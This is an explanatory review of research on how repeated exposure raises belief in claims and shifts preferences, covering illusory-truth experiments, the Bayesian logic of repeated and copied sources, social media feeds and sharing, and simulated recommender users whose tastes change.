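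In the second experiment, 126 students in Germany saw either a helpful or an irrelevant cue before each statement. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a helpful cue was that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Helpful cues made judgements much more accurate but did not significantly change the effect of repetition.

The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but this time neither fitted well. Both predicted a larger effect for false statements than for true ones, but the effect was larger for true statements. Shechter and Klauer suggest that the fluency-first model did worse because its mistaken prediction was more extreme. The first experiment is therefore better evidence for the knowledge-first model.

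Even if that model is right, knowing a fact doesn't guarantee protection against repetition, because people must also retrieve the fact at the right moment. The 2015 study classed some statements as known falsehoods even though up to 40% of people in an earlier test had got them wrong. Strong opinions don't guarantee protection either. Jiang and colleagues found that repetition raised belief in climate-sceptical claims among people who accept climate science.

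### The case for believing repeated claims

The effect is called illusory because repetition is assumed to be no evidence of truth. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) argues that this assumption is often wrong. People can't check most of what they hear, and much of it comes from sources that are usually right but sometimes make mistakes. When such a source repeats a claim, the claim is less likely to be a mistake. If the source never made mistakes, hearing the claim once would be enough, and repetition would add no evidence.

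An invented example shows how strong this reasoning can be. A reader at first thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, or odds of 1 to 1. Two sources investigate it separately, and each reaches the right answer 80% of the time. Each source therefore has a 0.8 probability of confirming the claim if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for each confirmation. The first confirmation raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and the second raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%.

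A third independent confirmation would raise the probability to 98.5%. The first adds 30 percentage points, the second 14 and the third about 4. Hassan and Barber found a similar pattern in their participants, whose belief rose most after the first showing and less after later ones. Orchinik and colleagues say that their more detailed model also reproduces these diminishing gains.

The rational account also predicts that repetition should lower belief when a source is usually wrong. If each source were right only 40% of the time, every confirmation would multiply the odds by 0.4 ÷ 0.6, and two confirmations would lower a claim's probability from 50% to 31%. Unkelbach's participants behaved much like this after training taught them that statements that were easy to process were false.

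Orchinik and colleagues tested the prediction by showing almost 5,000 people 16 news headlines in each of three rounds. For one group, 12 of the headlines were true, and for the other, only 4 were. Both groups saw three true and three false headlines that reappeared in the final test. In that test, the researchers report an illusory truth effect of 2.0 points on a 100-point scale across all headlines, and a difference of 1.5 points between the groups. The preprint of *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* also reports that most people in the mostly false group showed no illusory truth effect, and that some believed headlines less when they were repeated.

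An experiment with real sources had a similar result. In *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians*, 2,484 American partisans saw claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Repetition did not raise participants' belief in claims from a politician they distrusted.

Not every change of setting has this influence. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* found the effect with both low and high exposure to advertising. This is a problem for the rational account if people expect statements to be true less often in a setting full of advertisements, but the participants may not have applied that expectation to the statements they judged.

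### When the second encounter is a copy

The Bayesian calculation depends on the second source checking the claim for itself. If it repeats whatever the first source said, it will confirm the claim with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the odds are multiplied by 1 ÷ 1 and don't change. A reader who mistakes the copy for independent confirmation will be 94% confident when the evidence supports only 80%.

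| What the reader meets | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One source | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two independent sources | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One source and a copy of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| One source and a second that copies it half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The error grows with the number of copies. Someone who sees one report and nine copies of it, and counts all ten as independent, would put the odds at more than a million to one.

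Pillai and Fazio's experiments suggest that people easily make this mistake. In one, 229 Americans saw news headlines three times, each next to a photograph of the person who had supposedly shared it. Some headlines came from the same person every time and others from three different people. The average truth rating on a six-point scale was 3.66 for new headlines, 3.81 for those from one person and 3.79 for those from three. The last two figures did not differ significantly, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that the number of people made no difference.

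Participants also remembered the sources poorly. They estimated that 1.92 people had shared the headlines that came from one person, and that 2.11 had shared those that came from three. Even the third of participants who best distinguished the two kinds of headline rated them about equally.

Three people who share an identical headline might all have copied it, so Pillai and Fazio ran another experiment in which the three used different wording. The average rating was 3.82 for headlines shared by three people and 3.81 for headlines that one person repeated in the same words. All the headlines were true, and the researchers did not show the sources again when participants rated them.

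People judge repeated claims better when they can compare the evidence directly. Pillai and Fazio cite research in which people were more confident in a claim when several independent sources supported it than when one source repeated it. In a feed, unrelated posts separate the repetitions, so readers would have to remember who made the claim each time.

These results are compatible with a version of the rational account in which a person treats each repetition as new evidence, even when it comes from the same source. Such a person would respond the same way whether the repetitions came from one source or from several equally credible ones. This works as long as sources choose afresh what to say each time and tend to choose what is true, but it fails when the repetitions are copies.

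### When a ranking system decides what people see again

A ranking system affects which claims people see again, so repetition may not indicate truth. When someone sees a claim again, they should multiply their odds that it is true by the chance of seeing it again if it is true, divided by the chance if it is false. If the system repeats whatever draws reactions, and true and false claims draw them equally, this ratio is 1 and the repetition provides no evidence.

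In the earlier example of the two claims, people saw A every day because of a random choice on the first day, so the thirtieth showing was no better evidence that A was true than the first.

Repetition can be evidence against a claim. Suppose a system shows 30% of true claims again but 45% of false ones, because the false ones draw more reactions. A reader who thought a claim was 80% likely to be true should lower that to 73% after seeing it again. If the system instead repeated claims more often when reliable sources had checked them, repetition would be a good reason to believe a claim more.

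Independent sources don't solve the problem if the system chooses which of them the reader sees. Suppose ten honest sources, each right 80% of the time, investigate a claim independently, and four confirm it while six reject it. Together, the ten reports make the claim about 6% likely to be true. If the confirmations draw more reactions and the system shows only those, a reader who takes them for a fair sample will conclude that the claim is more than 99% likely to be true.

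People could in principle learn to give repetition less weight in such a feed, as Unkelbach's participants learned to do with ease of reading, but they would need to find out which of the claims they had seen were false. People find statements they know to be true easier to read than ones they know to be false, but there is no such difference when they don't know which are true. Experience may therefore teach them to associate ease of reading with what they already believe, whether or not it is true. A reader who accepts most of what a feed repeats would then have little reason to stop trusting repetition.

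## Repeated claims in news and social media feeds

Most experiments on the illusory truth effect use trivia that few people care about or can check. Feeds also carry political news, health advice, advertising and rumours. Many users already have opinions on these subjects, and they can often see how many people liked a post. Each of these differences could weaken the effect, and the pooled estimate for news headlines (*g* = 0.17) is well below that for plain statements.

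### False headlines in the format of a feed

For *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand took fabricated political headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and presented them as Facebook posts with photographs. In one experiment, 949 people saw six false and six true headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. About a minute later, they rated the accuracy of these headlines and 12 new ones from 1 to 4.

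False headlines received an average accuracy rating of 1.65 when they were new and 1.77 when participants had seen them before, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. This increase of 0.12 points is small compared with the gap of almost a full point between true and false headlines. Pennycook and colleagues emphasise that the number of participants who, on average, rated the false headlines as accurate nearly doubled, from 38 for new headlines to 73 for repeated ones. These were 4% and 8% of all participants.

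For half of the participants, the false headlines in the first phase carried a label that Facebook had introduced, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The label reduced willingness to share these headlines from 35% to 24% and lowered later accuracy ratings. Repetition still raised those ratings, and the increase did not differ significantly between the two groups. The published averages imply that the label roughly cancelled the effect of one earlier showing, since repeated headlines that had carried it were rated about 1.7 for accuracy, the same as new headlines in the group that saw no labels.

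Repetition also raised belief in false headlines that went against participants' politics, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for headlines that matched them. The effect persisted among headlines that participants did not remember seeing, so it doesn't depend on conscious recognition. In another experiment, it was still present after a week.

Lyons (2023) found a similar pattern in three nationally representative American surveys that repeated real political headlines after about two weeks. The effect was strongest in people over 60, though the differences between age groups were small.

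As with trivia, the effect of repeating a headline depends on what people were asked to do when they first saw it. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found that repetition raised belief in headlines people had first rated for interest, but not in those they had first rated for truthfulness.

### Claims that people have reason to reject

Some claims in a feed contradict what a user firmly believes, and others are too far-fetched for most people to accept. Jiang and colleagues tested the first kind in two experiments, using the climate-sceptical claims mentioned earlier. Participants read each claim for eight seconds and rated its truth 15 minutes later. The main analyses covered only people who accepted climate science, 47 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

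Bowes and Fazio (2026) studied repeated conspiracy theories in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* An earlier experiment had found that repetition increased perceived truth about four times as much for trivia as for conspiracy theories, but its participants had also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with. Bowes and Fazio therefore paired each conspiracy theory with a false trivia statement that people in earlier tests had found equally plausible. For example, they matched the claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind control with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land. The 296 participants rated how interesting half of the statements were, then immediately rated the truth of all of them.

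Both teams used a truth scale from 1 to 6, so the average ratings can stand side by side.

| Claims | New | Repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-sceptical, first experiment | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Climate-sceptical, second experiment | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| In line with climate science, first experiment | 3.57 | 4.32 | 0.75 |
| In line with climate science, second experiment | 3.70 | 4.56 | 0.86 |
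| Conspiracy theories | 2.83 | 2.91 | 0.08 |
| Trivia matched to the conspiracy theories | 2.80 | 2.95 | 0.15 |

In the second climate experiment, one earlier showing moved the average rating of sceptical claims from the "false" half of the scale to the "true" half. Ratings rose even among the 36 people most alarmed about climate change, from 2.97 to 3.50. In both experiments, the gain was larger for claims that agreed with participants' views. This difference was not statistically significant, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

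Repetition raised belief in the conspiracy theories about half as much as it raised belief in the matched trivia. This difference was not significant in the planned analysis (*p* = 0.061) but was in a second analysis of the individual ratings (*p* = 0.044). Bowes and Fazio calculate that their study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed. The study therefore gives good evidence that repetition slightly raises belief in conspiracy theories, but little evidence that it raises belief in them as much as in equally plausible trivia.

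Initial plausibility doesn't explain why the climate claims gained so much more from repetition. In the first climate experiment, new sceptical claims had about the same average rating as new conspiracy theories, yet their gain was six times as large. The procedures differed in many ways, and the climate estimates are less certain because Jiang and colleagues excluded over a third of the people who completed each experiment, mostly for failing a check meant to detect automated answers or for looking up claims. In the second experiment, each participant also rated only four sceptical claims.

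Some claims may be too absurd for a single repetition to make them more believable. Pennycook and colleagues tested statements that nearly everyone rejects, such as the earth being a perfect square. On a six-point scale, the average truth rating was 1.11 for new statements and 1.13 for repeated ones. For false trivia, repetition raised the average from 3.39 to 3.77.

### Like counts and advertising labels

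A post's like count shows how other people responded to it, so readers could use it instead of familiarity to judge whether the post is true. *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026) tested this with 165 people. Participants first rated how interesting they found 52 statements in plain text. After five minutes of unrelated tasks, they saw 80 statements laid out as Instagram posts, half of them repeated and half new. They judged each one true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

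For 82 participants, every post also displayed a like count, either 500 to 2,000 or 20,000 to 80,000. The other 83 saw no counts. The researchers assigned the counts independently of whether a statement was true.

Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer (the chance of that answer divided by the chance of the alternative) by 6.94. The published estimates imply that a typical participant called about 54% of new posts true and 89% of repeated ones. By a common conversion, this increase in odds is an effect of roughly 1.07 standard deviations, almost three times the pooled average for the illusory truth effect.

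The same estimates give the following figures for a typical participant.

| | No count shown | High count | Low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New posts called true | 55% | 57% | 49% |
| Repeated posts called true | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Confidence, new posts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Confidence, repeated posts | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Showing like counts did not significantly change the effect of repetition, but the estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds ratio to an increase of about 70%. Low counts made people less likely than high counts did to call a post true, mainly when the post was new. The evidence that like counts had less influence on repeated posts is clearer for confidence (*p* = 0.025) than for truth judgements (*p* = 0.086).

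Stump and colleagues also fitted a model to estimate how often people relied on different cues. In this exploratory analysis, participants relied on processing fluency for about 74% of repeated posts and knew the answer less than 1% of the time. When fluency did not lead to an answer, they relied on the like count in only 3% to 9% of cases.

The researchers deliberately chose trivia so difficult that participants called true and false statements true about equally often, which left more room for repetition to have an influence. The test came only five minutes after participants saw the plain statements, and the posts had no pictures. The 6.94 therefore shows how strong the effect of repetition can be when people have almost nothing else to go on, and is probably too high for a typical news story. The experiment did not test posts with only a few likes or show a like count when participants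 first saw the statements, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

Platforms also label paid posts, which could make users more sceptical of them. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports experiments in which people read 60 claims about invented brands. Prominent labels identified some claims as advertising and others as results of scientific studies, and some had no source. Advertising made up 20% of the claims for one group and 60% for the other. After a short arithmetic task, participants rated the claims without the labels.

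Among 527 people who only read the claims, repetition raised truth ratings by a similar amount in both groups. Claims labelled as advertising did not score significantly lower than other repeated claims (*p* = 0.052). In a second experiment, 519 people judged the truth of each claim as they read it, and they rated claims labelled as advertising lower both then and later. Their later ratings showed no illusory truth effect in either group. A label may therefore have a more lasting influence on people who are already thinking about whether a claim is true.

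### Two weeks of text messages

Laboratory experiments usually repeat statements within a single session, while a feed spreads repetitions over days or weeks. In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, Fazio, Pillai and Patel texted participants five trivia statements a day for 15 days and asked them to rate how interesting each one was. On day 16, 435 participants rated the truth of ten key statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey itself.

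Belief in both true and false statements rose with each doubling of the number of views. The researchers' coding of the data implies a gain of 0.25 points per doubling on a six-point scale, or one point between the first view and the sixteenth. (The article's text gives 0.25 as the gain per unit of the natural logarithm, which would make the total about 0.7 points.) A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line, as in Hassan and Barber's laboratory experiments.

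Some statements appeared on consecutive days just before the survey, and others at wider intervals. A statement with two views, for example, appeared either the day before the survey or eight days before it. The schedule made no significant difference to belief. This doesn't support the idea that spaced showings have a larger effect than showings in quick succession, but it suggests that a claim can become more believable without appearing every day.

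The setting was more realistic than a laboratory session, but participants were paid for each reply and knew that the messages mixed true and false trivia. They may have read each statement more closely than people do when scrolling, and they had little reason to argue with any of them.

### From belief to sharing

A recommender records only behaviour, so it can detect a change in belief only when people act on that belief. One way they do so is by sharing the claim, which may also expose other users to it.

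Vellani, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation*, tested whether repeating a statement makes people more willing to share it. In the first experiment, 160 people read 30 statements about health for six seconds each. They then rated these and 30 new statements from 1 to 100, both for truth and for how much they wanted to share them with other participants.

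| First experiment | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Truth rating, false statements | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| Truth rating, true statements | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| Willingness to share, false statements | 25.8 | 27.8 |
| Willingness to share, true statements | 51.9 | 53.9 |

Repetition increased willingness to share by about two points. The difference between true and false statements was about 26 points, so truth affected willingness to share much more than repetition did. In a second experiment, 100 people chose general knowledge statements for an imaginary Twitter account, and repetition again produced a small increase, from 2.30 to 2.43 on a six-point scale.

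The researchers argue that people share repeated statements more because they believe them more. In the first experiment, the link between repetition and sharing almost disappeared once they accounted for truth ratings. The second experiment is less convincing because the link stayed about as large after this adjustment, though the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Neither experiment changed belief separately from repetition, so it remains unclear whether belief causes the sharing.

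People may also share a repeated claim without believing it. The review *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes research by Effron and Raj, who showed people headlines, labelled as false, up to four times. Repetition made sharing the headlines seem less unethical, even to people who did not believe them.

The evidence on political news is less consistent. Vellani and colleagues call earlier results for political content mixed and suggest that partisan motives may mask a small effect of repetition, whereas Udry and Barber conclude in their review that repetition increases intentions to share news headlines. All these experiments measured what people said they would share, not actual sharing, which also depends on who will see the post.

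Other behaviour may not change with belief at all. In an experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who saw them once (averages of 2.56 and 2.18), but the two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Sharing a headline takes much less commitment than getting vaccinated, so it may respond to smaller changes in belief, although the experiment did not compare the two.

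In the scoring example from the description of ranking systems, shares had a weight of 10, and a post with a 5% chance of being shared scored 0.70. Willingness to share false health statements rose by about 8% of its original value. If actual sharing rose in the same proportion, the chance of a share would become 5.4%, and the score would rise to 0.74. That could move the post above close competitors, which would bring it more readers and more chances to be shared. Vellani and colleagues expect this kind of vicious circle, but their experiments cover only one cycle.

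### How feeds repeat claims without repeating posts

A platform can easily stop showing people a post they have already seen by keeping a list of those posts and leaving them out of later selections. This filter doesn't keep the claim itself out of the feed, because someone else may have written it as a new post, put it in a screenshot, or linked to a news report about it. Each version has its own identification number, so the filter lets it through. Posts that criticise the claim can also repeat it.

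If a user sees 100 posts a day and 1% of eligible posts make the same claim, the user will see that claim about once a day, or 14 times in two weeks, even if the feed never shows the same post twice. The number rises if the user responds to one of these posts and the system then selects more on the same subject. Pooled results for gist repetition suggest that different wording does little to reduce the illusory truth effect.

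To prevent this, a platform would have to recognise that differently worded posts make the same claim, and count how often each user has seen it. Recognising the same claim is harder than matching identification numbers, because a small change in wording can reverse a claim's meaning.

The total number of encounters with a claim doesn't measure the ranking system's contribution. People also meet claims through accounts they follow, in conversation and on television, and would see some of them several times in a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking system's contribution is the difference in encounters between the ranked feed and the chronological one, and the phone experiment suggests that the effect of this difference on belief depends on how common the claim already is.

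If belief rises by 0.25 points each time exposure doubles, and an unranked feed shows someone a claim 10 times while a ranked feed shows it 14 times, ranking adds only about 0.1 points to belief. If the unranked feed never shows the claim and the ranked feed shows it three times, ranking adds 0.5 points. By this reasoning, a ranking system would influence belief more by introducing an obscure claim than by showing a famous one a few more times. The calculation assumes that people respond to posts as they did to text messages about trivia.

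No published study appears to have measured how much feed ranking on a working platform adds to people's belief in claims by repeating them. Such a study would have to assign users at random to different rankings, count every version of each claim they saw, and later compare their belief in those claims. Researchers have switched X's ranked feed on and off to study its political effects, but that does not show whether ranking made particular claims more familiar or more believable. In the experiments on repetition, researchers chose which claims people would see again, so the results do not show what a ranked feed would repeat.

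## Simulated users whose tastes follow what they are shown

Repeated exposure can change what people like as well as what they believe. A recommender can benefit more directly from changes in taste than from changes in belief, because people tend to click on and play what they like. To study how these changes might build up over hundreds of recommendations, researchers use mathematical or language models as simulated users. The results depend heavily on the rules researchers choose for how taste changes, and experiments with real people suggest which rules are plausible.

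### How familiarity affects liking

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) recounts an early demonstration of the mere-exposure effect. In 1968, someone attended a course at Oregon State University inside a large black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly.

Laboratory experiments are better controlled. Psychologists typically show people unfamiliar images, such as characters from a script they can't read, and show some more often than others. They then ask how much people like each one. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, count more than 100 experiments in which people preferred what they had seen more often. Some psychologists attribute this to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in something familiar, and others to a wariness of new things that fades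 when nothing bad happens.

Mrkva and Van Boven propose that frequent items also stand out from the rest. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times, 0.20 when they appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when they appeared 243 times. Because these experiments also differed in other ways, Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own, varying the number of times an item appeared separately from its frequency relative to the others. Only relative frequency had a significant effect on liking. If feeds work the same way, an item gains little from repetition when everything around it is repeated just as often.

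The effect also depends on how much people liked the item at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, while unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. The effect does not always appear where psychologists expect it. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports on a team that did not find it with faces, possibly because people are reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on looks alone.

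### Boredom after many exposures

Liking eventually stops rising with repeated exposure. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a common explanation, which is that people first enjoy getting used to something and later become bored with it, probably sooner if it is simple. *Headlines win elections* notes that about ten showings usually produce a reliable mere-exposure effect, but that the effect can reverse for some kinds of item, especially after 30 or more.

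Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, looked for this rise and fall in the records of a music streaming service. They followed 125,000 users who each encountered at least one song from seven newly released albums 40 times within two months. The chance that a user played at least 30 seconds of a song rose over the early encounters, peaked at about the twelfth and then declined. For 30 classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, the chance only declined.

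The rise was small. The published equation implies that the chance of listening was about 79% at the second encounter, half a percentage point higher at the twelfth and roughly 75% at the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that the equation doesn't fit the data closely. They included only people who encountered a song 40 times, mostly fans, so anyone who lost interest early is missing. They didn't assign the songs at random either, so the records can't establish that repetition caused the changes.

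### Two weeks of news about dietary supplements

A feed can also show someone many different items about the same thing. In *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, Secară and Opre (2026) randomly assigned people in Romania to four groups and had them read one full-length article a day on 12 days over two weeks. One group read favourable articles about dietary supplements, another read unfavourable ones, and a third read both kinds on different days. A control group read about space exploration.

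Participants rated how effective and how harmful they thought supplements were, and how willing they would be to recommend them to a loved one. The table gives average total scores out of 300 for the 228 people who finished. Higher scores mean a more favourable attitude.

| Articles | Before | After two weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 190 | 206 | +16 |
| Unfavourable | 202 | 148 | −54 |
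| Both kinds | 200 | 176 | −24 |
| Space exploration | 204 | 188 | −16 |

Unfavourable articles had the largest effect, and the group that read them had a final score significantly below the control group's. The favourable group's score was not significantly above the control group's (*p* = 0.22). Because of a technical error, the mixed group always read an unfavourable article the day before an assessment, which may explain why its attitudes became more negative. A reaction-time test of automatic associations with supplements found no significant change in any group.

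Secară and Opre attribute the shifts to processing fluency, partly because participants trusted the different kinds of article equally. But every article also gave readers new reasons to think well or badly of supplements, and equal trust doesn't rule out ordinary persuasion. If mere exposure had been the main cause, people who kept reading about supplements should have come to like them more even when the articles were critical. The experiment is better evidence for the effect of one-sided reading on attitudes than for the effect of repetition. Two of its three questions asked what participants believed about supplements, so it didn't measure preference alone.

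### When the system shows its own prediction

Some recommenders display a prediction of the user's rating. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) tested whether this number pulls people's own ratings towards it, an effect called anchoring. An earlier version, in the proceedings of the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, describes the three experiments in detail.

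In the first, 206 people watched the same sitcom episode and rated it from 1 to 5. Most saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, supposedly based on their taste. Some were told that the system was in early development and its prediction was tentative.

| When the prediction appeared | Average rating after a 1.5 | Average rating after a 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
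| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, described as tentative | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave an average rating of 3.22. The prediction had about as much influence when it appeared after the episode as before it, so it probably affected how people chose their rating and not how much they enjoyed watching. When the system seemed unreliable, ratings no longer differed significantly between people shown high predictions and people shown low ones.

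In the second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered some of a real recommender's predictions by 1.5 points, which again shifted people's ratings in the same direction. In the third, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions distorted by various amounts. Their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point of distortion.

An anchored rating can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would rate a film 3 without seeing a prediction, but the system displays a 4. With a pull of 0.35, the person answers 3.35, and the system's error appears to be 0.65 points instead of 1. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* warns that such ratings also contaminate the data the system learns from. Anchoring this strong would not by itself create a runaway loop. If the system changed its prediction to 3.35 and asked again, the person would answer about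 3.12, which is closer to their original opinion.

### Tastes and items as lists of numbers

Curmei and colleagues simulated people whose underlying tastes change, not just their reported ratings. Their models represent each taste and each item as a vector, or list of numbers. In an invented example with two numbers, the first stands for sport and the second for cookery. A user named Alice has the taste (−0.5, 1), so she dislikes sport and likes cookery. A football clip is (1, 0) because it is all sport.

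To get Alice's rating of the clip, the model multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results: −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −0.5. It also adds random noise, which the calculations below leave out. After each recommendation, one of three rules changes her taste.

### Mere exposure as a rule

The mere-exposure rule moves taste a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the system shows:

change in taste = γ × (item − taste)

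Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast a user's taste changes. (It is unrelated to the γ that shrinks later rewards in reinforcement learning.) With γ = 0.1, each showing of the football clip closes a tenth of the remaining gap between Alice's taste and the clip. After *n* showings, 0.9ⁿ of the original gap is left.

| Showings | Taste for sport | Taste for cookery | Gap remaining |
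|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.35 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 48% |
| 22 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 10% |

Alice begins to like sport after four showings. If γ were 0.01, it would take 41.

As with the logarithmic curve for belief, each showing adds less than the one before. But the rule doesn't include boredom, so repeating a clip can never produce the rise and fall that Sguerra and colleagues found. The rule also has effects that go beyond the psychological evidence. Alice almost stops liking cookery, although she has seen nothing that would put her off it. A sports fan with the taste (2, 0) would like the football clip less after each showing, because the rule would pull the 2 down towards the clip's 1.

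Under a different rule, Alice's rating of the clip falls with repeated showings instead of rising. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that a person's taste moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike. It also keeps every taste vector at a length of 1, so Alice's initial rating of the clip becomes −0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the rating falls to −0.70 after seven showings and −0.97 after 22.

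The experiment with odours fits neither prediction well, since unpleasant odours became neither more nor less pleasant. Mrkva and Van Boven also cite evidence that exposure raises liking less for things people dislike than for neutral or pleasant things. The choice of rule determines whether simulated users who dislike an item come to like it or dislike it even more as they keep seeing it, and the human evidence doesn't clearly support either outcome.

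### Surprise and return to a baseline

Operant conditioning is learning from consequences. A rat that gets food whenever it presses a button, for example, will press it more often. Curmei and colleagues apply this idea to content that is better or worse than a person expected. Their rule is:

change in taste = γ × |*s*| × (±item − taste)

The surprise *s* is positive if the current rating is higher than expected and negative if it is lower, and |*s*| is its size without the sign. The rule uses +item when *s* is positive, which moves taste towards the item, and −item when *s* is negative, which moves taste towards the item's opposite.

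The expected rating is an average of the person's earlier ratings that gives recent ones more weight. Suppose Alice's last rating was 1.0 and the one before it was 0.4. If each rating counts half as much as the next more recent one, she expects (2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.4) ÷ 3 = 0.8. If she now rates an item 1.3, it exceeds her expectation by 0.5. The model applies the arctangent function, which limits the influence of very large differences, and gets *s* = 0.46. With γ = 0.1, her taste moves 4.6% of the way towards the item. A rating of 0.3 would move it 4.6% of the way towards the opposite. (The formula as printed subtracts the current rating from the expected one, which would reverse these movements and contradict the paper's own explanation.)

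Under this rule, a person's preferences repeatedly grow and collapse if the recommender always picks the item with the highest predicted rating. A pleasant surprise makes the person like the item more, so the system shows it again and the next rating is higher still. Eventually expectations catch up, and a slightly low rating becomes a disappointment. The person's taste then moves a long way towards the item's opposite, because the two are now far apart. Ratings fall faster than expectations, which causes further disappointments until the person has almost no preferences left. A chance pleasant surprise then starts the cycle again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, and suggest that their formula may give disappointment too much influence.

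Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for changes in happiness to fade. The evidence that Curmei and colleagues cite includes a study in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into it. Their rule moves taste back towards a fixed baseline, whatever the system shows:

change in taste = γ × (baseline − taste)

With γ = 0.01, half of any departure from the baseline disappears in about 69 steps. This decay is only loosely related to the song study, in which people tired of songs they were still hearing.

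The rules can operate together. If the system shows the same item at every step, with a pull of 0.1 towards the item and 0.01 towards the baseline, taste stops moving when the two pulls balance, which is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, of the way from the baseline to the item. If Alice's original taste is her baseline, her taste for sport ends up at 0.86 instead of 1. A weak tendency to return to old preferences therefore does little to counter constant exposure. If the item appeared at only one step in ten, with nothing else shown in between, her taste would stay about halfway between her baseline and the item.

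### A recommender that keeps taste moving

Curmei and colleagues tested several recommenders on these simulated users. Under the mere-exposure rule, recommending items at random left taste wandering around the neutral point, while always recommending the top-rated item made taste converge on one item. The patterns were similar when the researchers gave the system each simulated user's exact taste, so errors in estimating taste did not cause them.

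A common compromise, called softmax, usually picks items with high predicted ratings but sometimes picks others. A setting called β controls how strongly it favours the high ones. If two items have scaled predictions of 1 and 0, softmax picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, and 95% of the time when β is 3. Curmei and colleagues prove that, for people whose tastes never change, softmax gives the greatest variety possible at any required level of engagement. They define engagement as the average rating, and measure variety by how evenly a person's recommendations are spread over the available items.

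They then designed a recommender that beats softmax on both measures when tastes do change. It works like softmax but considers only items in the direction the person's taste has just moved. Suppose the system's estimate of someone's taste moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), away from sport and towards cookery. The person would still rate a football clip 0.8 and a pure cookery clip only 0.6, but the system rules out the football clip and may show the cookery clip. Showing the cookery clip pushes the person's taste further towards cookery. Repeating this leads the person in a circle through the whole range of items.

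Variety is high because the person sees many kinds of item over time, and engagement is high because the person's taste keeps adapting to them. In a simulation with 1,000 items and γ = 0.1, this recommender achieved more of both than softmax, but it did worse when tastes were fixed. The measure of variety ignores order, so a month of sport followed by a month of cookery counts as equally varied as alternating between them every day.

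Curmei and colleagues consider it undesirable to change people's preferences deliberately in this way, but an operator who looked only at engagement and variety would see an improvement. This is a reason to measure preference shifts directly, as methods that penalise them during training must do. The researchers designed this recommender by hand, so the result does not show whether a system would learn the tactic by itself.

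### How far the models resemble real users

Curmei and colleagues chose the values of γ themselves rather than fitting their models to data from real users, so the 22 showings in Alice's example are not an estimate of how quickly anyone's taste changes. The models also treat seeing an item as the same thing as choosing to play it, so they leave out the possibility that a person scrolls past. Psychologists developed operant conditioning to explain behaviour, so applying it to taste requires a further assumption.

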